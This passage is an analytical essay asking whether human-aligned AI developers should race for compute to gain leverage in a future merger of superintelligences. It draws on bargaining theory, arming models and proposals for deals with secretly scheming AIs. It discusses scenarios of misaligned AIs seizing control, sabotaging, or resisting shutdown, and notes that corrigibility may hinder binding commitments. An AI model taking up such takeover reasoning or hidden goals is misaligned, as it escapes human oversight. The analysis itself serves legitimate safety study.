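# Should human-aligned AI developers race for resources to gain leverage in a future AI merger?

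## What the question is and what it assumes

A merger of AI systems is a hypothetical agreement in which two or more systems with different goals replace themselves with, or bind themselves to, one system that pursues a compromise between those goals. Writers on AI safety have discussed the idea since at least 2008. They usually imagine superintelligences, systems far more capable than people, that each control large resources and could fight, trade with or join a rival. Each party's share in the compromise may be the weight of its goals in the new system or a fraction of the disputed resources.

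The idea matters to AI developers because one of the parties might act for people. A human-aligned AI system pursues what its human principals want, while a misaligned one has goals that differ from those its developers intended. If a human-aligned system will have to settle with a misaligned one, and the stronger party gets more, then the aligned system's developers seem to have a reason to race. Racing means gathering compute (computing power) and capability faster than they would without a rival, to the detriment of safety work. The alternative is restraint, which means growing more slowly than they could, either alone or by agreement with others.

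No merger of this kind has happened, so all the evidence is indirect. It comes from mathematical models, experiments with people and much weaker AI systems, the history of weapons programmes, what developers do now, and scenarios such as *AI 2027*, in which an American and a Chinese system strike a deal.

### Why rivals might merge

Such a deal is usually called a "value handshake". *Values handshakes*, a page on the discussion site LessWrong, defines it by quoting a long passage from *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander imagines a human-built AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meeting an alien one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. They could fight, but either might lose everything, and both would use resources on weapons that could have gone to paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might be left too weak to resist a third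 party, and the loser might destroy what they were fighting over. If both can forecast who would win, there is also little point in fighting. So they estimate each side's chance of winning, say 60 to 40, and each rewrites itself as a new system that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in that proportion.

The term is older than the essay. Alexander had already used it in a short story, *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, which he wrote around 2012 and reposted in 2017. In the story, a newly built superintelligence works out that an older and stronger one probably exists, and it bargains with a simulation of this rival, which has the same worry about something older still. Since neither can be sure it is the stronger, they agree in advance that whichever is stronger will protect the other's values. Alexander suggests that some pairs would go further and adopt the "vector average" of their two value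 systems. The newcomer concludes that the pact guarantees its "complete equality" with every earlier superintelligence. Being more powerful therefore gains a party very little, because the parties make the pact before they know which of them is stronger. Only the 2018 essay weights the parties' values by their strength, and even there Alexander adds that strong parties might choose to overweight weak ones, as a kind of insurance for the cases in which they themselves are weak.

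The mechanism goes back further, to *trade or merge?* (Dai 2008), a post to the mailing list SL4 that compared two ways for companies to cooperate. Companies that trade bear the costs of haggling, enforcing contracts and missing deals because one side knows something the other does not. Companies that merge avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs, the losses that come from managers and staff serving their own ends. Two AIs might avoid both sets of problems by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions (a utility function scores outcomes by how well they meet a goal), checking it once during construction, and giving it everything they own. Dai inferred that a whole society of AIs might merge voluntarily into one. Minds that cannot merge might instead rewrite themselves to share a goal, but someone trustworthy would have to verify the rewriting,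 and Dai noted that nobody would be left to do this once only two blocs remained.

A cautious merger could go in stages. The parties agree on a design, build the new system at a site both can watch, and gradually transfer their assets to it. They can program it to act purely for one party if the other withholds its assets, so that neither gains by cheating. Assuming the technology works, this solves the problem of enforcement. It doesn't settle how much weight the new system should give each party's values, which is what the argument for racing is about.

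What a party can demand depends on what it gets if the talks fail. Bargaining theorists call the two parties' fallbacks, taken together, the disagreement point or threat point. For example, a woman selling a used car has a $3,000 offer from a dealer, and a potential buyer can get an equally good car elsewhere for $4,000. Any price between those two leaves both people better off than walking away. If the dealer raises the offer to $3,600, she has more leverage and can hold out for a higher price. Leverage is whatever improves the terms a party can get: resources, outside options like the dealer's offer, and commitments that the other side believes.

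For two AIs, the fallback might be war. Suppose one has a 60% chance of winning everything, and the war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. On average, war is worth 48% of the original total to the stronger AI and 32% to the weaker, so by settling they would have the other 20% to divide between them. The odds of victory therefore fix a range of possible deals, but the AIs still have to choose one, and bargaining theory has several competing formulas for doing so.

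### Splitting the universe or summing the goals

AISafety.info's *What is a "value handshake"?*, an explainer for newcomers, describes two agreements the parties could make. AIs with incompatible goals would divide the universe into chunks sized by military strength or chance of victory, while AIs with compatible goals would merge into one system with a weighted average of their utility functions. Alexander thought merging was better than a treaty of partition. If some matter is better for paperclips and some for thumbtacks, a single system can put each to its best use without trading, and it also presents a united front to outsiders.

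The merged system maximises U = w·u₁ + (1 − w)·u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the utility functions of the two parties and w is the first party's weight. A weight of 0.6 need not secure 60% of the universe, because the split also depends on the utility functions. Suppose that a unit of matter makes either one paperclip or one thumbtack, and that u₁ is the number of paperclips and u₂ the number of thumbtacks. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a unit adds 0.6 to U as a paperclip and 0.4 as a thumbtack, so the merged system makes only paperclips. Alexander's 60–40 mix appears if additional units matter less and less to each party. With logarithmic utilities, for instance, the system maximises 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln(1 − x), where x is the fraction of matter that goes to paperclips, and the best x is 0.6.

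Two months after proposing mergers, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, found cases in which maximising a weighted sum of the parties' utilities does not work. Suppose one AI gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, another gets 1 unit if at least 60% becomes staples, and each gets 0 otherwise. They cannot both succeed, but they can both fail, by fighting or by splitting the universe in half. A merged AI that maximises the sum of their utilities will pursue whichever goal has the better chance, even if the difference is tiny. The party with the worse chance foresees this and refuses to merge. It would accept something like a coin toss, but standard decision theory never ranks a coin toss between two outcomes above both outcomes, so a merged AI that follows the theory has no reason to toss the coin.

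Different beliefs cause a similar problem. In Dai's second case, two AIs find a safe whose contents are worth 3 units to each. Trying one combination costs a dollar that would otherwise bring 2 units. Each AI is 90% sure of its own guess, and the guesses differ. On its own, each expects 2.7 units from trying. A merged AI that averages their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance and expect only 1.35 units from trying. It would leave the safe alone, so neither AI wants to merge.

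A reader's comment under Alexander's story points to a further problem. An AI that values every paperclip equally would prefer a 50.001% chance of the whole universe to a certain half of it, but only if fighting destroys nothing. If war destroys a fifth of the universe, the gamble is worth about 40% and the certain half is better. Still, the examples together make "share" a less straightforward idea than the slogan "more power, more of the future" suggests. Depending on the shape of the goals, a little more weight might change almost nothing, or it might change everything and so deter the other party.

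### The argument for racing, and where it can fail

The case for racing needs five premises:

1. A merger, or some similar settlement, between AI systems with different goals is likely.
2. The parties' shares will follow their relative power.
3. Compute and capability gathered beforehand are that power.
4. The system that holds the power will really be human-aligned.
5. The gain in share outweighs the danger that racing adds.

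A developer may have quite different reasons to race, profit among them, and nothing below bears on those.

Doubts about the first premise are mostly technical. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a short forum post, objects that AI systems increasingly look unlikely to have explicit utility functions, and that without them, merging two AIs' utility functions makes little more sense than merging two people's. It compares AIs reading each other's code to people coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. The objection is a good one against present systems but weaker against future ones, which might isolate the parts of their networks that encode goals and average the outputs. Designers may well also select for systems that can strike deals. The human-aligned side (its AI systems, the people they serve and their developers) faces a less obvious difficulty. A system that lets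 people shut it down or change its goals cannot easily bind itself to a partner that doesn't, so this safety feature may be an obstacle to merging. Research on interpretability and verification bears on this premise, as do experiments in which AI agents negotiate. Written scenarios can show that a merger is conceivable in detail, but not that it is likely.

*Agenda*, a research plan for trading with partly misaligned AIs, distinguishes two reasons to share with such a system. People might share because they care about its welfare or about fairness, in which case the terms reflect what they think is right. Or they might share because both sides have some power, in which case the terms depend on what each side could achieve or threaten alone. Premise 2 assumes that the second reason dominates, but in Alexander's story it does not. The relevant evidence is bargaining theory and experiments on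 whether people and AI agents divide things according to strength.

The best support for the third premise comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It supposes that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. People could divide into 99 groups, each as good at acquiring influence as the AI, and by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AI does. About 99% of the future would then go to things that people like. This argument doesn't require a merger, but it does require that for any strategy open to the AI, a group of people with similar resources has an equally good one. That may not hold if the AI cares only about expansion, because it may have options that people would refuse to copy.

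Resources may also be the wrong measure of power. Another comment on the story imagines a weaker AI that can ruin its own star systems and 99% of its rival's. Since either side could then destroy nearly everything, the commenter expects something like an even split, whatever each side owned beforehand. The stronger side keeps its advantage if attack is hard.

Power is relative, so a developer gains no leverage from a build-up that its rivals match. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay against a Western race to artificial general intelligence, argues that such a race virtually guarantees a Chinese one. Supporters of racing reply that rivals will go as fast as they can anyway. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in a 2024 passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, judged any arms-control equilibrium around superintelligence extremely unstable because the incentive to break out would be too great.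 If rivals match a developer's pace, racing gives it no advantage, but if they would race regardless, holding back leaves it behind. Economic models of arming describe when each happens, and past weapons programmes and the recent conduct of AI developers give some evidence of which to expect.

Haste threatens the fourth premise. *The Hopium Wars* expects both sides in a race to cut corners on safety. If they neglect alignment, the developer may enter negotiations with a powerful system that does not represent anybody's wishes. The compute it gathered for the human-aligned side would then give leverage to a misaligned AI and reduce humanity's share. Similarly, AISafety.info suggests that a handshake might leave humanity in an acceptable position if at least one party is aligned, but that unaligned AIs that people had hoped to play off against each other might cooperate and leave humanity weaker.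 Models of AI races and the safety practices of developers under competitive pressure are both relevant to this premise, but I would not expect either to settle how much a given amount of haste reduces alignment.

The last premise is a trade, and the objection to it is that a catastrophe leaves nothing to share. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post, works out when that objection holds. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds, nothing changes. A side that builds alone gains W and leaves the other worse off, unless it loses control of its AI, which happens with probability q and makes both sides lose D. Building alone is therefore better than a mutual pause only if (1 − q)W > qD, or q < W/(W + D). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Below the threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which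 each side builds whatever the other does. Above it, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold off if it is sure the other will, and the hard part is giving both sides that assurance.

The model has no merger because the first superintelligence defeats all later ones. Adding a merger would probably strengthen the case for restraint, since a leader that has to settle wins less than everything, which lowers W and therefore the threshold. But a commenter on the post pointed out that winning could mean using all reachable resources for one's own values, which might make W at least as large as D and the threshold at least 50%.

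Grace (2026) argues more generally in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for selfish people. Companies are racing, but that does not show that racing is in their interest. Estimates of the risk of catastrophe bear on premise 5, as do models of the tradeoff between that risk and a larger share. But the premise also depends on how much worse it is to lose everything than to end up with a small share, which is a question of values that no experiment will answer.

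## Bargaining theory: how power, risk and commitments set the shares

Political scientists have long modelled states as bargainers that have no authority above them and can fight if talks fail. Two AIs considering a merger would be in a similar position. In these models, more power gets a party a larger share, but how much larger depends on what a fight would destroy, how much each party fears losing, and which promises and threats the other side believes.

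### The range of deals that beat war

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) works out which deals both sides prefer to a costly fight. Suppose two parties dispute a prize worth 1. The first would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost them c₁ and c₂ respectively. If both care only about their average result, war is worth p − c₁ to the first party and 1 − p − c₂ to the second. Both therefore prefer any deal that gives the first party a share between p − c₁ and p + c₂. This range is c₁ + c₂ wide, so it exists whenever war costs anything. In Fearon's example, two people can divide $100 peacefully or pay $20 each to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

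Extra power moves this range. If p rises by 0.1, the lowest share the first party will accept and the highest share its rival will concede both rise by ten percentage points. But power doesn't determine where in the range they settle. In Fearon's example, each person might get $31 or $69.

Picking one point takes another rule, and the best known is the one that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It selects the split that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. Suppose that war destroys a fraction d of the prize, as Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, assumes. War is then worth p(1 − d) to the first party and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the second. If the first party gets a share x, the gains from settling are x − p(1 − d) and 1 − x − (1 − p)(1 − d). They always add up to d, the part of the prize that peace saves. The product of two numbers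 with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal, so each party gets its war value plus half of d:

x = p(1 − d) + d/2

If two AIs had 60–40 odds of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize, they would thus settle at 58–42. The table gives the first party's share for other cases.

| Fraction destroyed by war (d) | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.8 | Share gained per ten points of p |
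|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| 0.2 | 58% | 66% | 74% | 8 points |
| 0.4 | 56% | 62% | 68% | 6 points |
| 0.8 | 52% | 54% | 56% | 2 points |

A ten-point increase in a side's probability of winning a war, p, raises its share by ten points if war destroys nothing, but by only six if war destroys 40% of the prize. As the fraction destroyed, d, approaches 1, the split approaches 50–50 whatever the odds, because neither side would have anything left to win. The stronger side loses leverage as war becomes more destructive because it expects to win more of what the war would destroy.

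That result depends on how war does its damage. If each side instead loses a fixed amount (c₁ or c₂) whoever wins, the Nash split gives the first party p + (c₂ − c₁)/2, so raising p by ten points raises its share by ten points, however destructive the war. A party can then also gain leverage by reducing its own losses from war. Reducing them by 0.1, perhaps with better security or hidden backups, adds five points to its share without increasing its power to attack. This matters for AI developers because some defensive measures require much less haste than building up capability.

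Nash's rule also assumes an even-handed bargain. Other division rules discount threats and so tie shares less closely to strength, while an ultimatum can give one side everything that peace saves. In the simplest of Powell's games, one party makes a single offer, giving its rival exactly what war is worth to the rival and keeping the rest. With p = 0.7 and d = 0.4, the first party gets 42% if the rival makes the offer and 82% if it does so itself. Raising p to 0.8 adds six points in either case, whereas the right to make the offer adds forty.

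All these calculations assume that the parties agree on p. If both of Fearon's bargainers were certain of winning, each would value the fight at $80, and no division of $100 would satisfy both. A deal exists only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 100% plus the combined cost of war as a percentage of the prize. Two rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, but each has private information and a reason to exaggerate or hide its strength. One of Fearon's cases is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Many Russians thought little of the Japanese army, and the historian Ian Nish suggested that Japan's deliberate secrecy may have been one reason. A side gains nothing in bargaining from a capability its rival doesn't know about, and the rival's ignorance may even lead to war. AIs able to inspect each other might avoid this mistake,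 though a developer that reveals its strengths also shows a rival what to copy or attack.

### Fear of losing everything

A party is risk-averse if it prefers a guaranteed half of the prize to a coin toss for all of it. Most people would prefer the guaranteed half if the prize were the future of humanity, but an AI that values each additional paperclip equally would be indifferent between the two.

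Suppose the first party's utility is the square root of its share, while p = 0.7 and d = 0.4 as before. War gives it a 70% chance of the surviving 60% of the prize, for an expected utility of 0.7 × √0.6, or about 0.54. The certain share with the same utility is 0.54², or about 0.29. The party would therefore accept as little as 29% to avoid a war that would give it 42% on average. Risk aversion widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to war, as Fearon notes, but the added deals all give the risk-averse party less than 42%.

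If the stronger party has square-root utility and its rival is risk-neutral, the stronger party's share under the Nash split falls from 62% to about 54%. A risk-neutral party would get the same share with only a 56% chance of winning, so risk aversion has the same effect here as lowering the stronger party's chance of winning by about fourteen points. The share falls because the two parties differ in their attitudes to risk. When both have square-root utility, the stronger one gets about 65%, slightly more than it would if both were risk-neutral.

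This weakens the simple form of premise 2, since a human-aligned side with 70% of the power might get little more than half. Such a side may still have reason to gather more power. In the example, raising p from 0.7 to 0.8 increases the risk-averse party's Nash share by about eight points, compared with six for a risk-neutral party. The risk-averse party gains more because extra power also reduces the risk it fears. But if gathering power is itself dangerous, risk aversion also counts against doing so.

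The human-aligned side might try to hide its fear, but that would be hard if the merger requires each system to open its goals to inspection. Even without inspection, a rival could infer the fear from human history.

### Commitments made before the talks

A weak party can sometimes get more by making it impossible for itself to accept less. Suppose again that p = 0.7 and d = 0.4, that both parties are risk-neutral, and that the weaker one irrevocably commits to fight unless it gets just under 58%. The stronger party would get 42% by fighting and slightly more by giving in, so it gives in. The weaker party ends up with almost 20 percentage points more than under the Nash split. Without the commitment, p would have to fall by about 33 points to give it the same gain.

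Advanced AIs might be much better than people at making binding commitments. A person who promises to walk away can change their mind, but an AI could perhaps rewrite itself or build a successor that cannot. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how two such agents, Alice and Bob, might behave. Each chooses a "program", a procedure that decides what the agent will demand and what it will do if the talks fail, and that can depend on the other agent's program. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's would eventually give in, and otherwise accept no less than 50% and fight if they disagree.

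The model has two phases, divided by the moment when each agent first knows which single program the other has committed to. Before that moment, an agent can do three things:

- commit to some constraint on its program, such as never accepting less than half, or handing its decisions to a successor
- open or close channels through which it learns of the other's commitments
- prepare, by thinking or by developing better ways to commit.

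The programs then exchange demands. If the demands are compatible, the agents split the resource to match. If they are incompatible, as when Alice has locked in a demand for 50% and Bob one for 70%, each agent takes its outside option, which may be war.

Much of the contest therefore takes place before anyone bargains. Alice might want to commit to a sophisticated program that she can't yet make credible. Bob could exploit the delay by committing to a high demand, but only if he expects the news to influence her. She may respond by blocking any news of his commitment until hers is ready. This is dangerous because Bob may do the same, and then each commits without knowing what the other has done.

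A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. Each needs some time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's. They are then bound to fight over the extra 20%. A commitment that lapses when it meets an incompatible one could prevent this, but a rival that knows about the escape clause can make a high demand and wait for the commitment to lapse. Each AI therefore has some reason to leave the clause out.

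Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* argues that even arbitrarily capable agents might make incompatible demands, because they might start from different assumptions or reason differently when computing time is limited. Letting agents read each other's code makes cooperative promises checkable, but it also makes aggressive commitments more credible and thus more attractive.

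DiGiovanni's model is a conceptual framework and produces no numbers. It assumes that all commitments are fully credible, that neither agent has private information, and that only two agents interact, so reputation plays no part. It also leaves out the AIs' developers, whose choices may determine which commitments their systems can make. Unlike the Nash split, it does not assume that the parties will coordinate on any particular solution. In this model, resources still matter because they determine what each agent gets if talks fail. But a richer agent can lose much of the value of its resources to a poorer rival that commits first, or in a war that neither side wanted.

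Some researchers hope to make such failures less harmful without settling who deserves what. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. It aims to make conflict less harmful while the parties go on bargaining as if it were just as harmful as before. In one example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents are choosing the values of a successor, and their programs demand 50% and 80%. If talks fail, one of them would normally set off a doomsday device. Each agent keeps its demand but adds a clause saying that if talks fail and the other side has a matching clause, both will fight without the device. Another method is to adopt a surrogate goal, which means that an agent deliberately comes to care about something extra so that a rival will threaten that instead of what the agent originally valued.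 If the rival carries out its threat, it does less damage.

Because the demands stay the same, neither side gives up bargaining power. In the Nash formula, a less destructive war makes each point of p more valuable, which would strengthen the incentive to race. A safe Pareto improvement should avoid that side effect. But an agent that expects failed bargaining to do little damage may choose a higher demand, and its partner may then refuse to take part. Developers could also rule the method out by accident if they strictly ban an AI from changing its values without human approval, because the AI could not then adopt a surrogate goal when no human could be consulted.

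### A rival that is about to grow stronger

So far, p has been constant. A developer that races intends to raise it, which creates what political scientists call a commitment problem. A party that is about to become stronger may want to promise not to exploit its strength later, but its rival has reason to doubt the promise if nobody can enforce it.

Powell works out when this leads to war. The parties divide a stream of benefits period by period, and either can attack at any time. Suppose that war destroys a fifth of the benefits, and that the rising party's chance of winning will go from 50% to 80% in the next period. If the rival attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40% of the original stream. If the rival waits, the rising party will soon be able to get 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, by fighting, and will not settle for less. That leaves the rival at most 36%. Even if it received everything in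 the first period, a patient rival would prefer to attack.

In general, with patient parties, war follows if Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising party's chance of winning and d is the share that war destroys. The left side is what the rival gains by fighting before the shift. With d = 0.2, war follows only if Δ exceeds 25 percentage points, so a rise from 50% to 70% would have left room for a deal. The condition compares one period with the next, so the same growth spread over many periods need not lead to war.

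This is a problem for the case for racing, because racing adds the most leverage when a rival has the most reason to strike first. When war destroys only 5% of the prize, a ten-point rise in p adds 9.5 points of share, but an expected jump of little more than five points is enough to provoke an attack. When war destroys half or more, no jump is large enough to provoke one, but each point of p adds half a point of share or less. The model also distinguishes the pace of growth from its amount, and the danger of attack comes from sudden jumps.

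An advantage to attacking first has a similar effect, because a party that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to attack. Powell adds that the cost of staying armed can also lead to war. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States into war or towards dictatorship. Keeping a lead in compute would probably require constant spending too, and a party might decide that fighting once would cost less than maintaining its lead indefinitely.

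A completed merger would remove much of the problem, because the party gaining power could not reopen the terms. The danger comes before the parties can build and verify the merged system, when their relative power might also be changing fastest.

An agreement to show restraint might cover that period. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state would not give up some of its future strength. In his basic model, two states bargain over territory and over the resources that decide who would win a war. War never occurs in equilibrium, however large the shift in power would otherwise have been, because the rising state can hand over enough capability to make its promise believable. Chadefaux's real-world examples of such bargains include demilitarised zones, the negotiations over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the 1987 US-Soviet treaty limiting intermediate-range missiles.

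Bargaining over power doesn't always work. On 30 July 1914 the French prime minister ordered troops to withdraw ten kilometres from the German border, and the two countries were at war within a week. Chadefaux finds that such bargaining can fail if one side cares more about the future than the other does, or if more than two parties are involved. It can also fail because of domestic politics, or because many sources of power are valuable in themselves. AI has all these difficulties. Several companies and states are involved, and compute earns money and is used for research as well as providing leverage, so giving it up means losing more than pulling back troops does.

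The permanence of a merger also complicates bargaining over its terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides cooperation into two phases, in which states first bargain over terms and then enforce them. He argues that the longer a deal will last, the more a slightly better one is worth, so states bargain harder and delay agreement in the hope that the other side will give way. He agrees with earlier theorists that enforcement is easier when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats can expect retaliation. But he suggests that his account explains the early Cold War arms competition better than their theory, which held that long-term dealings make cooperation easier.

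A merger is the extreme case, because each percentage point of share might apply to everything the merged system ever does. Both parties would have reason to hold out for a larger share, and a party that expected to grow stronger would have another reason to wait. The prospect of a merger may therefore encourage parties to build up resources when a shorter agreement would not.

### Early deals with misaligned AIs

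People might be able to make deals with AIs before any bargain between superintelligences. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs that secretly have their own goals but are too weak to have a good chance of taking over. People could offer such an AI something it wants in return for help against more dangerous systems built later. The AI might agree, since those later systems may not share its goals either.

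The share of the future an AI would accept depends heavily on how much it trusts people to keep their word. Suppose that an AI has a 10% chance of seizing everything and gets nothing if it tries and fails. If it were sure that people would keep their promise, it would accept any share above 10%. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that they will, it needs more than 20%, and if it thinks the chance is 10% or less, no offer is enough. The lowest acceptable share is the AI's chance of success divided by its confidence in the promise. Redwood Research makes the same point in general terms and treats credible commitment as the central difficulty.

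If the AI is risk-averse, that now works in people's favour, because it will accept a smaller share. With square-root utility and an even chance that people keep their word, the AI would settle for a 4% share. Some misaligned AIs might want only modest things, such as continued operation or a good score, and so accept even less.

Whether a deal is feasible also depends on whether each side can trust what the other offers. The developer controls most of what the AI sees, so the AI may suspect that the offer is a test to expose it. A company also has no authority to promise a share of the universe on humanity's behalf, and a later government could confiscate whatever the company had paid. Small payments that the AI can use at once avoid some of these problems. People can check evidence of past sabotage on the spot, but a promise never to attempt a takeover is hard to verify until it is too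 late. Deals for evidence or checkable work therefore look more practical than deals for good behaviour.

Gathering resources helps here only to the extent that people need something to offer, and they already control nearly everything an early AI could want. Better security lowers the AI's chance of success, and a record of honest dealing makes it more confident that people will keep their word, so both reduce how much people must offer to reach a deal. Rapid capability growth is likely to have the opposite effect, because it shortens the period when AI systems are strong enough to be worth making a deal with but not too strong to accept what people can offer.

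Some bargaining power may also be counterproductive. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* quotes the law professor Peter Salib on agents wholly under another's control: "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one." An AI that expects deletion if anyone discovers its goals has little to lose by attempting a takeover, even if it is unlikely to succeed. Salib's argument applies best to a system that is strong enough to make the attempt but unsure of success.

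Some agreements may also be worth making before anyone knows who will be strong. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) accepts that people usually have good reason to delay lasting commitments until they know more, but points out that some deals benefit both sides only while they share the same uncertainty. Suppose two parties have square-root utility, and one will end up with 80% of the resources and the other with 20%. If each has an even chance of being the stronger, each values its prospects as much as a guaranteed 45% of the resources, so both prefer to agree on an equal split. Once one party knows it is ahead, it has no selfish reason to sign. Agreeing early provides the insurance imagined in Alexander's story without needing the simulations. It also carries a risk, because the parties may bind themselves to goals that they would later reject.

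### Shares that change after the merger

Even a signed agreement may not keep each party's weight fixed. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies which policies are Pareto-optimal for an agent that acts for two principals whose goals and beliefs may differ. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one principal better off, in that principal's own judgement, without making the other worse off. When the principals share the same beliefs, the agent should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities with constant weights, a result that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, but this method does not give a Pareto-optimal policy when their beliefs differ.

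In the paper's example, Alice and Bob will share a cake that neither has seen. Alice is 90% sure that it is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Each values half the cake at 20 units and the whole cake at 30. If their robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. Neither cares about the colour, but both would prefer an agreement that amounts to a bet on it, in which the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30, or 27 units.

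Under the general rule, the agent judges each principal's interests using that principal's own beliefs, unlike the merged AI in Dai's example of the safe, which averaged their beliefs. The agent also multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that the principal's beliefs gave to what the agent has since observed, so weight shifts toward whoever predicted better. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1, a ratio of nine to one.

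Over time this could outweigh any initial advantage in power. Suppose the human-aligned side starts with a weight of 70%, and its rival assigns each of the next fifty observations a probability one-ninth higher than the human-aligned side does. The human-aligned side's weight would fall to about 1%. Good forecasting would then be worth more than a large stock of compute, although a more capable system may well have both.

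The human-aligned side could avoid such a loss by adopting its rival's forecasts before the merger wherever they are better. Critch and Russell assume that each principal knows the other's beliefs and still sees no reason to change its own. If the parties instead pool their evidence until they agree, the weights keep their starting values. The choice is harder for a side that cannot tell whether its rival's evidence is honest, since accepting false evidence would also harm it. The theorem also doesn't specify how the parties choose the starting weights, so power could still set them.

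Critch and Russell treat racing as the result of a failed agreement, not as preparation for one. Their paper considers two nations deciding whether to deploy one powerful AI system together. If they cannot agree on what it should do, each may prefer to build its own, which could lead to an arms race that leaves both with less time to make their systems safe. Critch wrote the paper mainly to help avert such a race, and the paper recommends early work on AI designs that several owners can share. The mathematics does not show that nations would choose a shared system if one existed. But each side has less to gain from building alone when joint ownership can offer it better terms.

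## Economic models of arming before a settlement

The bargaining models above take each party's power as given or let it grow on a fixed schedule. Economists who study conflict add an earlier stage, called arming, in which each party chooses how many resources to devote to the power to win a conflict instead of to production. The parties then settle without a fight, so their arms affect only the terms. A developer that races for leverage in a merger is in much the same position, because it invests first, hopes never to fight, and expects a larger share to make up for the resources it used.

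### A worked example

Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, use a simple contest of this kind. Suppose two parties hold 1 unit of resources each and spend G₁ and G₂ on arms. Total arms are S = G₁ + G₂, which leaves 2 − S to divide, and each party's share equals its fraction of the arms. The first party therefore gets

U₁ = (G₁/S)(2 − S) = 2G₁/S − G₁

Buying more arms increases the first party's share but leaves less to divide. Its payoff is highest where the derivative, 2G₂/S² − 1, equals zero. This gives S² = 2G₂, or G₁ = √(2G₂) − G₂. The same calculation for the second party gives S² = 2G₁. Both conditions hold only if the parties spend the same amount G, with (2G)² = 2G, so G = 0.5.

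Together, the two parties spend half of their combined resources on arms. They split the remaining unit evenly and get 0.5 each, though an even split without any arms would have given them 1 each. Neither can safely disarm alone, because a party that spends 0.01 units against an unarmed rival gets all of the remaining 1.99. They arm as heavily for a settlement as they would for a war, because a war in which the winner takes everything would give each party the same average payoff as this split.

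### What restraint costs

If one party openly limits its arms to g and the rival chooses its best response, total arms are √(2g) and the restrained party gets √(2g) − g.

| Restrained party's arms | Rival's arms | Restrained party's share | Restrained party gets | Rival gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.4 | 0.494 | 45% | 0.494 | 0.611 |
| 0.25 | 0.457 | 35% | 0.457 | 0.836 |
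| 0.1 | 0.347 | 22% | 0.347 | 1.206 |

Cutting arms by a fifth lowers the restrained party's payoff by about 1%, while cutting them by four-fifths lowers it by 31%. Mild restraint barely lowers the payoff because the party gets a smaller share of a larger total, and the two effects almost cancel. The rival also arms less in response. If the rival kept its arms at 0.5, arming only 0.1 would leave the restrained party with a payoff of 0.233.

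The model has no risk of catastrophe, so the only loss from arming is the resources spent on it. That risk is the main argument for restraint in AI development, and adding it would make restraint look better. On the other hand, arms in the model produce nothing useful, whereas a developer can use the compute it gathers for research or sell it to customers. The table also gives no weight to the rival's gain, but a human-aligned side might care a great deal if restraint more than doubled what a misaligned AI received.

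Wealth brings less leverage in this contest than advocates of racing assume. Garfinkel and Syropoulos find that both parties spend the same amount on arms and split the remainder evenly, as long as neither starts with less than a quarter of the total resources. For example, if one party starts with 1.4 units and the other with 0.6, each still spends 0.5 on arms. If they start with 1.7 and 0.3, the poorer party spends everything it has on arms and the richer one spends 0.47. The richer party then gets 61% of the remainder, although it started with 85% of the resources.

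In Christiano's example, people hold 99% of the world's resources and end up with about 99% of the influence. In the contest, by contrast, an AI that holds 0.02 of the 2 units spends all of it on arms, and people do best by spending 0.18, which gives them 90% of the remainder. They could limit the AI to 1% only by spending all 1.98 of their units, which would leave nothing to divide. This result assumes that all resources are open to dispute. If people could keep most of theirs out of the AI's reach, their wealth would count for much more.

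### When the prize is much larger than the budget

Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining Versus Fighting*, separates the prize from the parties' own resources and varies how much power counts. The prize is worth T, and the first party's share of it is

γ·G₁/S + (1 − γ)/2

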